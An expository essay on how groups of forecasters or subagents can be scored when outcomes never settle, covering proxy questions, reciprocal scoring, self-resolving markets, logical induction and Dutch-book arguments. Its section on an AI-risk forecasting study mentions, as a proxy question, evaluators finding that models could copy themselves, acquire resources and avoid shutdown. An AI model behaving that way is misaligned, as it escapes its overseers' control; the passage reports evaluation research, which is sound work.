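| Recovers | Recovers | 50% | 0% |
| Dies | Dies | 50% | 0% |
| Dies | Recovers | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers | Dies | 0% | 50% |

When the rows are added up, both subagents predict that half of the patients would recover if treated and half would recover if untreated. They therefore predict the same results for any trial of this kind, however large, so betting on the trial shifts no influence between them. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same patient. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

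Unequal recovery rates narrow the possibilities but don't settle how many patients the treatment saves. If 60 percent recover with the treatment and 40 percent without it, the treatment must save at least 20 percent of patients. But it might save as many as 60 percent and kill the other 40 percent.

Trials can do more if doctors can measure some difference between the two kinds of patient beforehand. If B thinks the treatment saves people with one blood type and kills people with another, a trial that records blood types will show whether B is right. For a chronic illness, doctors can also give and withdraw the treatment several times in one patient, if they can assume the patient returns to the same state each time. The first method doesn't help if B thinks the difference can't be measured, and the second doesn't help if the outcome is death.

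For many purposes the dispute doesn't matter. A doctor who wants to save as many patients as possible needs only the two recovery rates. But suppose a treated patient dies and his widow asks whether the treatment killed him. A puts the probability at zero, while B puts it at one because B believes that everyone who dies after treatment would have lived without it.

The dispute also matters to a group that considers killing a patient worse than failing to save one. Suppose it gives each death the treatment causes twice the weight of each death it prevents, and the treatment has a side benefit worth a tenth of a life per patient. A values treating a patient at 0.1. B values it at 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.1, or −0.4. The group treats its patients only if A has more than four fifths of the influence, and nothing it can observe about these patients will change A's share.

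### How much trials recover

Trials can settle most disagreements about rejected actions, because most of these disagreements are about how often something works, and the group can usually try the action later. The main obstacle is the number of trials needed. Telling a success rate of 0.55 from one of 0.45 takes about 150 trials, and a group may never run that many if the action is rare or expensive. Smaller differences take more trials to detect, but each wrong decision also does less harm.

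When a group makes a choice only once, trials help only as far as its subagents agree to learn from similar cases. That may be a great deal for a dam and very little for an action without precedent. Recovery rates limit disagreements about a single occasion but don't settle them. These disagreements affect far fewer decisions, mainly those about blame and those in which the group gives more weight to harm it causes than to harm it allows.

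## Can subagents be scored before, or without, an outcome?

Waiting and running trials both depend on the group eventually seeing the disputed outcome or one like it. Even if it never does, it may still see a related event next year, the opinions of its other subagents, or the price at which they trade the claim. Forecasting researchers and economists have designed payments based on each of these. Such payments can shift influence between subagents, but not always toward the one who is right.

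### Proxy questions

A *proxy question* is one that the group can settle soon and that it thinks bears on a question it can't. For example, A gives a probability of 0.9 that the ice sheet will collapse in ninety years, and B gives 0.1. They expect the same water levels until then, but the group can also measure the ice. Suppose both think the sheet's edge has a 0.6 chance of thinning quickly in the next ten years if the sheet is going to collapse, and 0.2 if it isn't. A then gives fast thinning a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and B gives it 0.24. They can bet on the thinning, and the result changes both their influence and their opinions.

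Now suppose B thinks that shedding ice at its edge relieves the strain on a sheet and makes it safer. B therefore gives fast thinning a 0.2 chance if the sheet is going to collapse and 0.6 if it isn't. B's probability of fast thinning is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, the same as A's, so they have no reason to bet against each other on it.

| | A's probability of collapse | B's probability of collapse | A's influence | Group's probability of collapse |
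|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before measuring | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same link, edge thins | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Same link, edge does not thin | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Opposite links, edge thins | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opposite links, edge does not thin | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If A and B agree on the link, more signs help quickly. If the sheet is going to collapse, about eight independent signs of this strength would take the group from even odds to 20 to 1 in favor of collapse. If A and B hold opposite views of the link, more signs widen their disagreement. When 60 percent of a long list of signs appear, A becomes nearly certain that the sheet will collapse and B nearly certain that it will hold. When only 20 percent appear, their conclusions are reversed. Either way each keeps half of the influence, because A and B gave the same probability as each other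 to every possible list of signs.

B might also think that thinning is unrelated to collapse, and give thinning a 0.4 chance whether or not the sheet later collapses. If the edge thins, A's share rises to 0.58 and the group's probability of collapse rises to 0.60, although B's stays at 0.1. A has gained influence by forecasting the thinning better, which is some evidence for A's theory of ice but doesn't test A's forecast of collapse.

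The group can sometimes test a disputed link between a sign and an outcome on other cases where both are known. Doctors check a new blood test against biopsies, and A and B could bet on ice sheets whose edges thinned in the past and whose later fate geologists can work out. Such cases may exist for distant outcomes, but they can't exist for a crab's pain, because nobody has ever observed the pain to compare it with the behaviour.

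### Looking for proxies in a dispute about AI

The best evidence on how much proxies help when people disagree comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

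For eight weeks in 2023, the skeptics and the concerned participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not to anything they had heard in the project.

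The main task was to find proxy questions that would settle by 2030. The participants and researchers proposed about 250. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The strongest question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to remove more disagreement than any other.

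The study works through the numbers for the middle pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

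Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two views into a single 22 percent chance of a finding, and so expected the gap to shrink by about 5 percent, to 21.5 points. Even this reduction depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the proxy. The gap shrinks on average only if a finding is less likely than Yael thinks. If Yael's probability of 31.5 percent is right, the gap will stay at 22.7 points on average, and if Blake's is right, it will average 20.9.

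If Blake and Yael were subagents with equal influence, a finding by 2030 would raise Yael's share of the influence to 0.68 and the group's probability of catastrophe from 11.6 to 20.7 percent. If there were no finding by then, Yael's share would fall to 0.45 and the group's probability to 8.8 percent. The group would learn something either way, but Blake and Yael would still disagree about as much as before.

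Participants disagreed about what the answers to many of the other questions would imply. If most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 2 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change. Even the strongest question divided the concerned participants. Some thought a finding by METR would be bad news because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner, while others thought it would be good news because the tests had caught the danger in time. One wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." Popular yardsticks were less useful. Learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4 percent a year until 2030 would not change the median estimate on either side.

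The participants may have found few good proxies partly because much of the dispute is about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The two sides gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Events before 2030 are weak evidence about the year 2450. Also, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently think they are more than 10 percent likely to raise that to 1 percent later.

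The 5 percent is the yield from a single question. The study didn't measure the effect of several events all going the same way, which could move people much further. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most forecasts, and there were only 22 of them, chosen because they disagreed. Still, they knew the subject and had good reason to look hard, so the low yield is probably not just bad luck.

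For each side, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether respected people who shared its view would change their minds. Both sides therefore treated the opinions of people they trusted as evidence about AI.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes using opinions, which a group can observe immediately, to score forecasts that nobody can check. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she comes. If she expects the other group to work hard and to be about as good as she is, her best guess of their median is also her best guess of the truth.

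But forecasters can do just as well with other guesses. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy forecaster says zero, one who runs a quick search says 100 million, and one who builds a serious model says 500 million. If Anna, Bob and Charlie all say zero, none of them can gain by switching alone. The same is true if they all say 100 million or 500 million.

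Karger and colleagues rule out the two easy answers by assuming that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know that someone does. They also assume that every forecaster expects hard work to lead the others to the same number. This amounts to assuming a *common prior*, meaning that people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence.

A forecaster also has reason to ignore what only she knows. If she has read an important article that nobody has translated, the other team's median won't reflect it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent.

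In the first test, in June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, when the answers could be checked. These included COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told a random third that the five people closest to the real outcomes would each win $100, another third that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that winners would be drawn by lot. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was –0.53 for people judged by outcomes, –0.52 for people judged by the panel, and –0.34 for the lottery group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, and both were clearly better than the third. People judged by outcomes did slightly better on a second measure, which took account of how well people judged their own uncertainty.

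This shows that people will make a real effort when a panel's opinion decides the prize, but not that two groups predicting each other would do as well. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants predicted superforecasters rather than one another. The participants may have assumed the superforecasters were close to the truth, and the superforecasters themselves competed to match real outcomes. Each question also settled within four weeks, so any lasting difference in priors had little chance to matter.

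The second test was closer to the intended use. Two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 would follow from each of thirteen policies or bundles of policies. No one can check such estimates, because only one course of events happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the two teams' estimates were closely correlated and ranked the policies roughly as a leading scientific paper did. The match with the paper only mildly impressed the blog's author, since the forecasters could have found the paper and reported its results, as he would have done. The agreement between the teams is even weaker evidence, because the prize rewarded agreement.

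The method quickly goes wrong when subagents have different priors. Suppose that 70 of 100 equally influential subagents give crabs a 0.2 chance of feeling pain and 30 give them 0.8, so the median is 0.2. Suppose also that the group scores each subagent by its average logarithmic score, calculated as if the median were the true probability, and shifts influence accordingly. Each round then reduces the minority's influence relative to the majority's by a factor of 2.3. After four rounds, the minority's share has fallen from 30 percent to 1.5 percent, even though no subagent has learned anything about crabs. A subagent that expects this and wants to keep its influence will report 0.2 whatever it believes.

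Lehmann describes the simplest such schemes, which pay people when their answers match, as disguised games of guessing what the majority thinks. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if she doubts that others will know the species. Scoring against a group's median improves on this, because a median is often more accurate than any one member, but only if each forecaster trusts the median more than her own opinion. A subagent that has heard the others' views and kept its own doesn't trust the median more.

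### A market that settles on its own last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the panel with a forecaster who knows more than the people being scored. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts, and gives a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed chance, say 5 percent, so it runs for 20 forecasts on average and no forecaster knows whether she is the last. The final forecast is treated as the truth for scoring.

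A forecaster who changes the probability from $q_0$ to $q$ earns

$$r\,\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0},$$

where $r$ is the final forecast. If she moves it from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market ends at 0.8, she gains 0.17. If it ends at 0.4, she loses 0.17. On average she does best by setting $q$ to the value she expects $r$ to have. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is there because a forecaster close to the end has two reasons to misreport. If the final forecaster sees her forecast and little else, she can profit by misleading him. If he doesn't see it, she does better by shading her forecast toward what he would have thought without her evidence. Both incentives weaken when many other people, each with independent evidence, forecast in between, because the final forecaster then knows so much that one false report hardly affects him. The paper proves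 that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Forecasters also have no reason to collude by all repeating the same number, since they would earn nothing.

The proof needs five assumptions. First, the forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this of one another. Second, different evidence leads to different probabilities, so others can infer a forecaster's evidence from her forecast. Third, the forecasters' evidence is independent given the truth. The fourth concerns how much the evidence a forecaster can expect depends on whether the claim is true. Fifth, the forecasters share a common prior, and all know that they do. Srinivasan and colleagues note that these are nearly the assumptions behind ordinary prediction markets. The common prior is the problem for subagents, because people who share a prior and keep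 exchanging opinions end up agreeing. The assumption therefore excludes the disagreements that remain after subagents have learned one another's views.

Suppose again that 70 percent of forecasters give a probability of 0.2 that crabs feel pain and 30 percent give 0.8, and that none of them has any evidence to add. If the final forecaster states her honest opinion, the average final forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Everyone earns most by reporting 0.38, which none of them believes. This number is the average of the opinions they started with, so they didn't need a market to find it.

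Even 0.38 is not secure, because the final forecaster doesn't know that she is the last and may also report what she expects the next person to say. If everyone expects 0.6, everyone reports 0.6 and nobody does better by reporting something else. Investors would say that the contract lacks a *fundamental value*, which is the worth of the payments an asset will eventually make from outside the market. A share pays dividends and a contract on rain pays according to the weather, but this contract pays only according to a later opinion. Karger and colleagues trace the idea of paying people this way back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

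The criticism is much weaker when forecasters share a common prior. Each forecaster then adds evidence about the real question, so the final opinion is tied to the truth even though nobody ever sees it. Such a market could work well when many people hold scattered evidence and interpret it in the same way, for example when moderators judge whether a post breaks a website's rules. When priors differ, the market pays forecasters for predicting which kind of person will forecast last.

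Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for scoring answers that nobody can verify and concluded that organisations should not adopt them yet, because the evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak. Most are too complicated for people to see why honest answers would score better. Lehmann also recommends scoring against the real outcome whenever there is some chance of observing it. For example, a journal that can repeat only one of ten experiments can still get honest forecasts about all ten by choosing which one to repeat at random.

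### Selling before the answer arrives

A trader can profit from other people's opinions without a special scheme. If she buys a contract at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6, she gains 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

Astral Codex Ten suggests using a chain of markets to overcome the long wait for distant outcomes. Suppose the question is whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. A market that opens in 2095 pays according to the answer. One that opens in 2090 pays according to the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to today, so nobody has to tie up money for more than five years. The post concedes that traders in one long market could already sell after five years. But a chain of markets could also offer bets on the range in which the next price will fall. A trader who knows that the right price is 52 percent instead of 50 could double her money on such a bet, whereas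 holding the contract would earn her 4 percent.

The whole chain depends on the real answer in 2100. If a market's chain never ends in an answer, each contract is worth only what the next buyer will pay for it.

Subagents' earnings from reselling a bet depend on why its price moves. In the town with the sea wall, the group's probability that the sea will reach the top of the wall starts at 0.49 and goes up to 0.85 if the sea rises fast in the first two decades. Subagent A thinks a fast rise is likely, so A would buy at 0.49 and hope to sell at 0.85. A's profit would come from predicting how fast the sea rises in those two decades, which A could just as easily have bet on directly.

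The price of an unobservable claim can also move for reasons unrelated to the claim. In the earlier example, rain raised the group's probability that crabs feel pain from 0.18 to 0.25, because the subagent who forecast the rain also believed that crabs feel pain. Someone who was sure it would rain could have bought contracts on crab pain at 0.18 and sold them at 0.25, gaining influence by judging the weather well, even with no opinion about crabs.

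If A and B are observationally equivalent and together hold all the influence, the price never moves, so neither can gain by reselling.

### Prices for sentences that nobody can prove

The continuum hypothesis is a clear mathematical example of a claim that never settles. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. A contract that pays a dollar when someone proves the hypothesis or its negation from those axioms will therefore never pay.

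Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Critch and three colleagues proposed in 2016, nevertheless gives such sentences stable prices. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims while a computer gradually works out their proofs. Each day a market sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences and accepts trades at those prices. The prices qualify as a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably fast can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A contract on a proved sentence is worth a dollar, and one on a refuted sentence is worth nothing. When other sentences remain undecided, the trader's holdings are valued under every combination of true and false that the proofs so far leave open.

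Suppose the price of a contract on the continuum hypothesis kept swinging between 0.35 and 0.65 forever. A trader could buy one contract whenever the price fell below 0.4 and sell it whenever the price rose above 0.6. She would never risk more than 0.4, and each round trip would earn her at least 0.2 whether or not the hypothesis is true. Her gains would grow without bound, so a logical inductor's price can't behave this way. The same strategy works for narrower swings, such as between 0.50 and 0.51, so the price must converge even though no proof will ever arrive.

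The limit stays away from 0 and 1 because of the contracts a buyer could keep, not the ones she could resell. If the price sank steadily toward 0, she could never resell a contract for more than she paid. But suppose she buys one contract when the price first drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, and keeps them all. Together they cost less than a dollar, but if the price went to 0 she would end up with an unlimited number of them. Since no proof ever refutes the hypothesis, the rule still allows for the case in which it is true and every contract is worth a dollar. In that case her gain is unlimited, so a logical inductor can't let the price go to 0. The same strategy, applied to contracts on the negation, keeps the price from going to 1.

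The two arguments rest on different kinds of profit. The trader who exploits the swings ends up with cash, while the one who collects cheap contracts has only paper gains that no one will ever redeem. If the rule counted only cash, a price could slide steadily to 0 without breaking it. The prices of undecidable sentences stay between 0 and 1 because logical induction gives full weight to possibilities that no proof has excluded. Subagents who bet influence behave similarly, because one that believes in the continuum hypothesis loses nothing to one that doesn't as long as they agree about which proofs will turn up.

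### What fixes the limit

Some properties of the limiting prices don't depend on the traders. The limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to one. If the axioms prove that one sentence implies another, the second can't have a lower limiting price than the first. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the limiting price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute has a floor, which is lower for sentences that take a longer computer program to write down. But the floor includes a constant that varies from one logical inductor to another, and a single sentence such as the continuum hypothesis could still have almost any limiting price between zero and one.

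Two logical inductors can settle on different prices for the same hypothesis. Suppose the price settles at 0.5 in one market. Define a second market in which the odds on the hypothesis are always four times as high, and the other prices are adjusted to match, as they would be for someone who started with a stronger belief in the hypothesis and then learned from the same proofs. There the price settles at 0.8.

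The second market is also a logical inductor, because if a trader could exploit it, another trader could exploit the first. For every purchase in the second market, the other trader could buy a bundle in the first that gains or loses four times as much if the hypothesis is true and the same amount if it is false. Such a bundle always exists at the first market's prices. For example, a contract bought at 0.8 in the second market gains 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and loses 0.8 if it is false. If the first market's price is 0.5, the matching bundle is 1.6 contracts, which gains 0.8 or loses 0.8. So if one trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk in the second market, the other could do the same in the first, which is impossible because the first is a logical inductor.

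Multiplying the odds by 10 or by a thousandth works equally well, so the limit can lie anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. The traders the market started with, and how much money each had, determine the limit, just as the starting shares determine a group's probability of crab pain.

Two people can learn every theorem in the same order, avoid every sure loss, and still give the continuum hypothesis probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 forever, if they set prices in separate markets and no one trades in both. A trader with access to both would buy at 0.5 in one and sell at 0.8 in the other, making 0.3 each time without needing any view on infinite sets. Her trades would push the prices together, to a level that depends on how much money was behind each.

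## Do betting arguments for precise probabilities hold when bets may never settle?

The two people who forever give the continuum hypothesis probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 each have a single number for it. According to a well-known argument, rational believers must have a single number for every claim, because anyone whose numbers break the rules of probability can lose money for certain. That loss is no longer certain if a bet may never settle.

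1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a simple case. Someone pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains today, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.10 and will collect a dollar, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Prices that add up to less than a dollar also expose her to a sure loss if she has to sell tickets at the prices she would pay for them. If she values the tickets at 30 and 20 cents, a gambler can buy both from her for 50 cents and collect a dollar.

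The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti turned this into a theorem. In his game, a bookmaker posts a price for each claim and must accept however many tickets a gambler then decides to buy or sell at that price. She is safe from certain loss if and only if her prices obey the rules of probability, so the prices of a claim and its negation must add up to one.

The betting game gives every claim a single number because the bookmaker must buy and sell at the same price. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) lets the two prices differ, and yields ordinary probabilities exactly when they are equal for every claim. Someone who would buy a ticket for at most 10 cents and sell it for at least 80 isn't guaranteed to lose money. An argument for precise probabilities therefore has to show what is wrong with having different buying and selling prices.

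De Finetti also assumed that every bet settles. He counted a claim as an "event" only if the circumstances that would verify or disprove it "have been fixed in advance". Flaminio, Godo and Hosni quote this remark in *Zero-probability and coherent betting* and note that he mentions the requirement only in passing in his major works. Without this requirement, the gambler who pays 50 cents for both tickets may never collect his dollar.

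Flaminio, Godo and Hosni price claims that can never settle, using the example of an electron whose position or energy an observer can learn, but not both. "The electron has this position and this energy" may turn out false, but nobody can confirm it. A ticket on it therefore never pays, and anyone who buys one for more than zero is sure to lose. The same is true of the other three combinations of position and energy, so all four tickets have a price of zero, even though by ordinary logic one of the combinations must hold.

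A ticket that will never pay out is worth nothing, however probable the claim. Tickets on "crabs feel pain" and "crabs feel no pain" are both worthless, but it would be odd to conclude that both claims are almost certainly false.

### Tickets that pay only on proof

Many claims may or may not ever be settled. Suppose a chemical spill came from either a mill or a farm. Someone gives a 0.3 chance that investigators will trace it to the mill, 0.2 that they will trace it to the farm, and 0.5 that they will never find out.

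*Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) describes a rule that the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed for such cases. A ticket pays a dollar if the claim follows from what people eventually learn, and nothing otherwise. The fair price is then 0.3 for a ticket on the mill and 0.2 for a ticket on the farm. A gambler who buys both for 0.5 collects a dollar if the investigators succeed and nothing if they fail, so the seller is not certain to lose money.

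Jaffray proved that prices under this rule avoid certain loss exactly when they fit a *belief function*, a generalisation of probability also known as a Dempster–Shafer function. It starts from the chance $m(B)$ that people will learn that the truth lies in the set $B$ and learn nothing more specific. The belief in a claim $A$ is the total chance of learning something that implies it:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B).$$

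For the spill, $m$ is 0.3 for the mill alone, 0.2 for the farm alone, and 0.5 for the pair. The belief that the mill did it is 0.3, but the belief that one of the two did it is 1, because anything the investigators might find would imply it. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) derives the same functions from the payout a ticket guarantees to someone who will learn only that the outcome lies in some set.

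Some prices still guarantee a loss under Jaffray's rule. Suppose a passing lorry could also have caused the spill, and a bookmaker buys and sells tickets at 0.3 for the mill, 0.2 for the farm and 0.4 for "the mill or the farm". A gambler sells her the first two tickets for 0.5 and buys the third for 0.4. He keeps 0.1, and his ticket pays whenever one of hers does. The combined ticket can cost more than the two separate tickets, since investigators might rule out the lorry and get no further, but it can't cost less without exposing her to this loss.

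Someone whose prices don't add up to one may still have precise probabilities. The chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 are all single numbers, and they add up to one. They don't settle whether the mill did it in the cases that the investigators never solve. Someone who blames the mill for a tenth of those cases gives it a total probability of 0.35, and someone who blames it for nine tenths gives it 0.75. Both set the same price for every ticket, and so does someone who refuses to divide the unsolved cases and says only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. Under Jaffray's rule, the threat of certain loss gives people a reason to have consistent chances for what they will learn, but no reason to have a single probability for what will stay hidden.

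The range from 0.3 to 0.8 is 0.5 wide, which is the chance that the tickets never settle. A short online note, *Imprecise Probability I*, says that the gap between a buyer's price and a seller's price measures doubt about whether a bet will resolve. The gap can measure that doubt, but a trader may also leave one because she has no settled opinion or fears that the other side knows more, so her prices alone don't reveal the reason.

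### How the payment rule sets the price

Jaffray's rule is one of several ways to treat a ticket on a question that nobody answers. The table applies four of them to the same chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

| If nobody finds out, a ticket | Price for the mill | Price for the farm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| returns its price | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| pays half a dollar | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
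| pays a full dollar | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

None of these prices leads to a certain loss. Whether the two add up to one depends on the contract.

The second row is a called-off bet. Its price of 0.6 is 0.3 divided by the 0.5 chance that the investigators succeed. This is the probability that the mill did it if the investigators succeed. It differs from the overall probability that the mill did it whenever one culprit is easier to catch, for example because the mill keeps better records than the farm. The person who gave the mill an overall probability of 0.35 and the person who gave it 0.75 would both pay 0.6.

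Prediction markets often avoid the problem by setting a deadline, after which "not proved" counts as "no". The prices are then 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to one, but the second ticket now pays if nobody traces the spill to the mill in time, whether or not the farm caused it.

*On Generalizing Kolmogorov* (Dietz, 2010) makes a similar point about supervaluationism, a logic for vague statements in which "this hill is a mountain" may be neither true nor false. If the ticket is refunded when the statement is neither, its price is the probability that the statement is true given that it is either true or false. If the payment matches the statement's degree of truth, the price is the average degree of truth. If the ticket pays only when the statement is true, the price is the probability that it is true.

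Dietz prefers the last rule, which pays only if the statement is true, because it never makes a conclusion cheaper than a premise that entails it. In this logic, "the hill is a mountain" entails "the hill is definitely a mountain". Suppose the first statement has a 0.3 chance of being true, 0.2 of being false and 0.5 of being neither. The second then has a 0.3 chance of being true and is otherwise false, so a ticket on it costs 0.3 under all three rules. If tickets are refunded when a statement is neither true nor false, a ticket on the first costs 0.6, so the conclusion is cheaper than the premise. Under the rule Dietz prefers, both tickets cost 0.3.

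### Weatherson's alternative

Another response to unsettled bets is to change the logic. In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2001) considers whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted, murdered his former wife. A winning ticket on either answer pays a dollar plus market interest from the day of the bet, so the buyer loses nothing by waiting. Weatherson argues that someone might still sensibly offer less than 50 cents for each ticket, because there is a good chance that nobody will ever find out the answer.

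Weatherson builds on the philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that people who bet on a claim generally care whether someone will discover that it is true, not whether it is true. This fits intuitionistic logic, in which nobody may assert "A or not A" without grounds for asserting one of the two. So on Weatherson's account, a ticket on "A or B" pays only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B would pay.

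For the spill, a ticket on "the mill or the farm" is then worth 0.5, compared with 1 on Jaffray's account. Jaffray keeps classical logic, in which either the mill or the farm must have caused the spill, but drops the rule that the prices of incompatible claims add up. Weatherson keeps that rule, but it is no longer certain that one of the two tickets will pay.

In Weatherson's version of the certain-loss argument, a person is incoherent if she values one bundle of tickets above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. He proves that she avoids this if and only if her prices obey the rules of probability with intuitionistic logic in place of classical logic. The proof assumes that she values a bundle at the sum of its tickets' values, which he calls "obviously unrealistic and economically suspect". Dietz objects that the method doesn't carry over to other logics as Weatherson hoped,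 because betting arguments in supervaluationist logic support different rules.

Harman didn't recommend intuitionistic probability. He thought basing logic on probability was a mistake because it would lead to intuitionistic logic. Weatherson addresses his case mainly to people who already doubt that a claim can be true if no evidence could ever establish it. Most people think that either the mill or the farm caused the spill, even if nobody ever learns which. For them, Weatherson's numbers describe the value of tickets, not what anyone should believe.

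### Claims that can settle only one way

Some claims can be confirmed but never refuted. Astronomers may one day find life on a distant planet, but they will never finish checking every planet. Suppose someone gives life elsewhere a probability of 0.4 and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that anyone will ever find it. If a ticket pays 1 only when its claim is proved, a ticket on "there is life elsewhere" is worth 0.1 to her and a ticket on "there is none" is worth nothing, although she thinks the second claim is more likely.

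Refunds distort betting prices even more. If a ticket on life elsewhere is refunded when the bet never settles, the buyer can't lose, as with coin B in the debate over futarchy. The ticket is then worth buying at any price below a dollar, even for someone who gives life elsewhere a probability of one in a million, as long as she thinks there is some chance that someone will find it.

Claims that something never happens have the opposite problem. "No earthquake will ever destroy this dam" could be proved false, but it can never be proved true. A ticket that pays only if the claim is proved is therefore worth nothing, and a ticket that pays unless the claim is refuted has no date on which the winner can collect.

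A claim may also settle only one way because somebody controls the evidence. *Imprecise Probability I* gives the example of an adversary who reveals a fact only when it suits him. Suppose a company will publish a trial of its drug only if the drug works, and an investor gives that a probability of 0.4. A ticket that pays 1 if the drug works is worth 0.4 to her, while a ticket on failure is worth nothing if only a published result can settle the bet. But she knows the company's policy, so if it has published nothing after a few years, she can infer that the drug failed. If the contract let an umpire draw the same conclusion, the ticket on failure would be worth 0.6. Many supposedly one-sided claims may become two-sided in this way, depending on what the bettors agree to count as evidence. This does not work for the claim that a crab feels pain, because there is no result that anyone could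 be withholding.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives the best-known recent argument against a range of probabilities. In its example, a person knows she will be offered two bets in quick succession. She cares only about money and values each dollar equally, and her opinion about the claim H won't change between the offers. Bet A costs her $10 if H is true and wins her $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins her $15 if H is true and costs her $10 if it isn't.

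Someone with a precise probability for H always takes at least one of the bets, because she expects to gain from bet A if her probability is below 0.6 and from bet B if it is above 0.4. Someone whose probability is the range from 0.1 to 0.8 can refuse both, if she may refuse any bet that has an expected loss at some probability in her range. Elga says that refusing both is irrational, because accepting both would have gained her $5 for certain.

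| She accepts | H is true | H is false | H never settles | Lowest average for 0.1 to 0.8, if H settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet A only | –10 | +15 | 0 | –5 |
| Bet B only | +15 | –10 | 0 | –7.50 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Elga considers and rejects several rules that would stop the agent from refusing both bets. She could bet as if her probability were 0.45, the midpoint of her range, but she would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. If her evidence is too thin for a precise probability, it is hard to see how it could justify such a precise price. She could narrow her range each time she acts, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. But once she has refused A, B offers her the same money as if A had never been mentioned, so Elga sees no reason why she should then have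 to accept it.

Elga's conclusion applies to each believer separately, so two people with the same evidence can hold different precise probabilities, and subagents don't have to agree. But it is a problem for a group that treats its members' disagreement as a range of probabilities.

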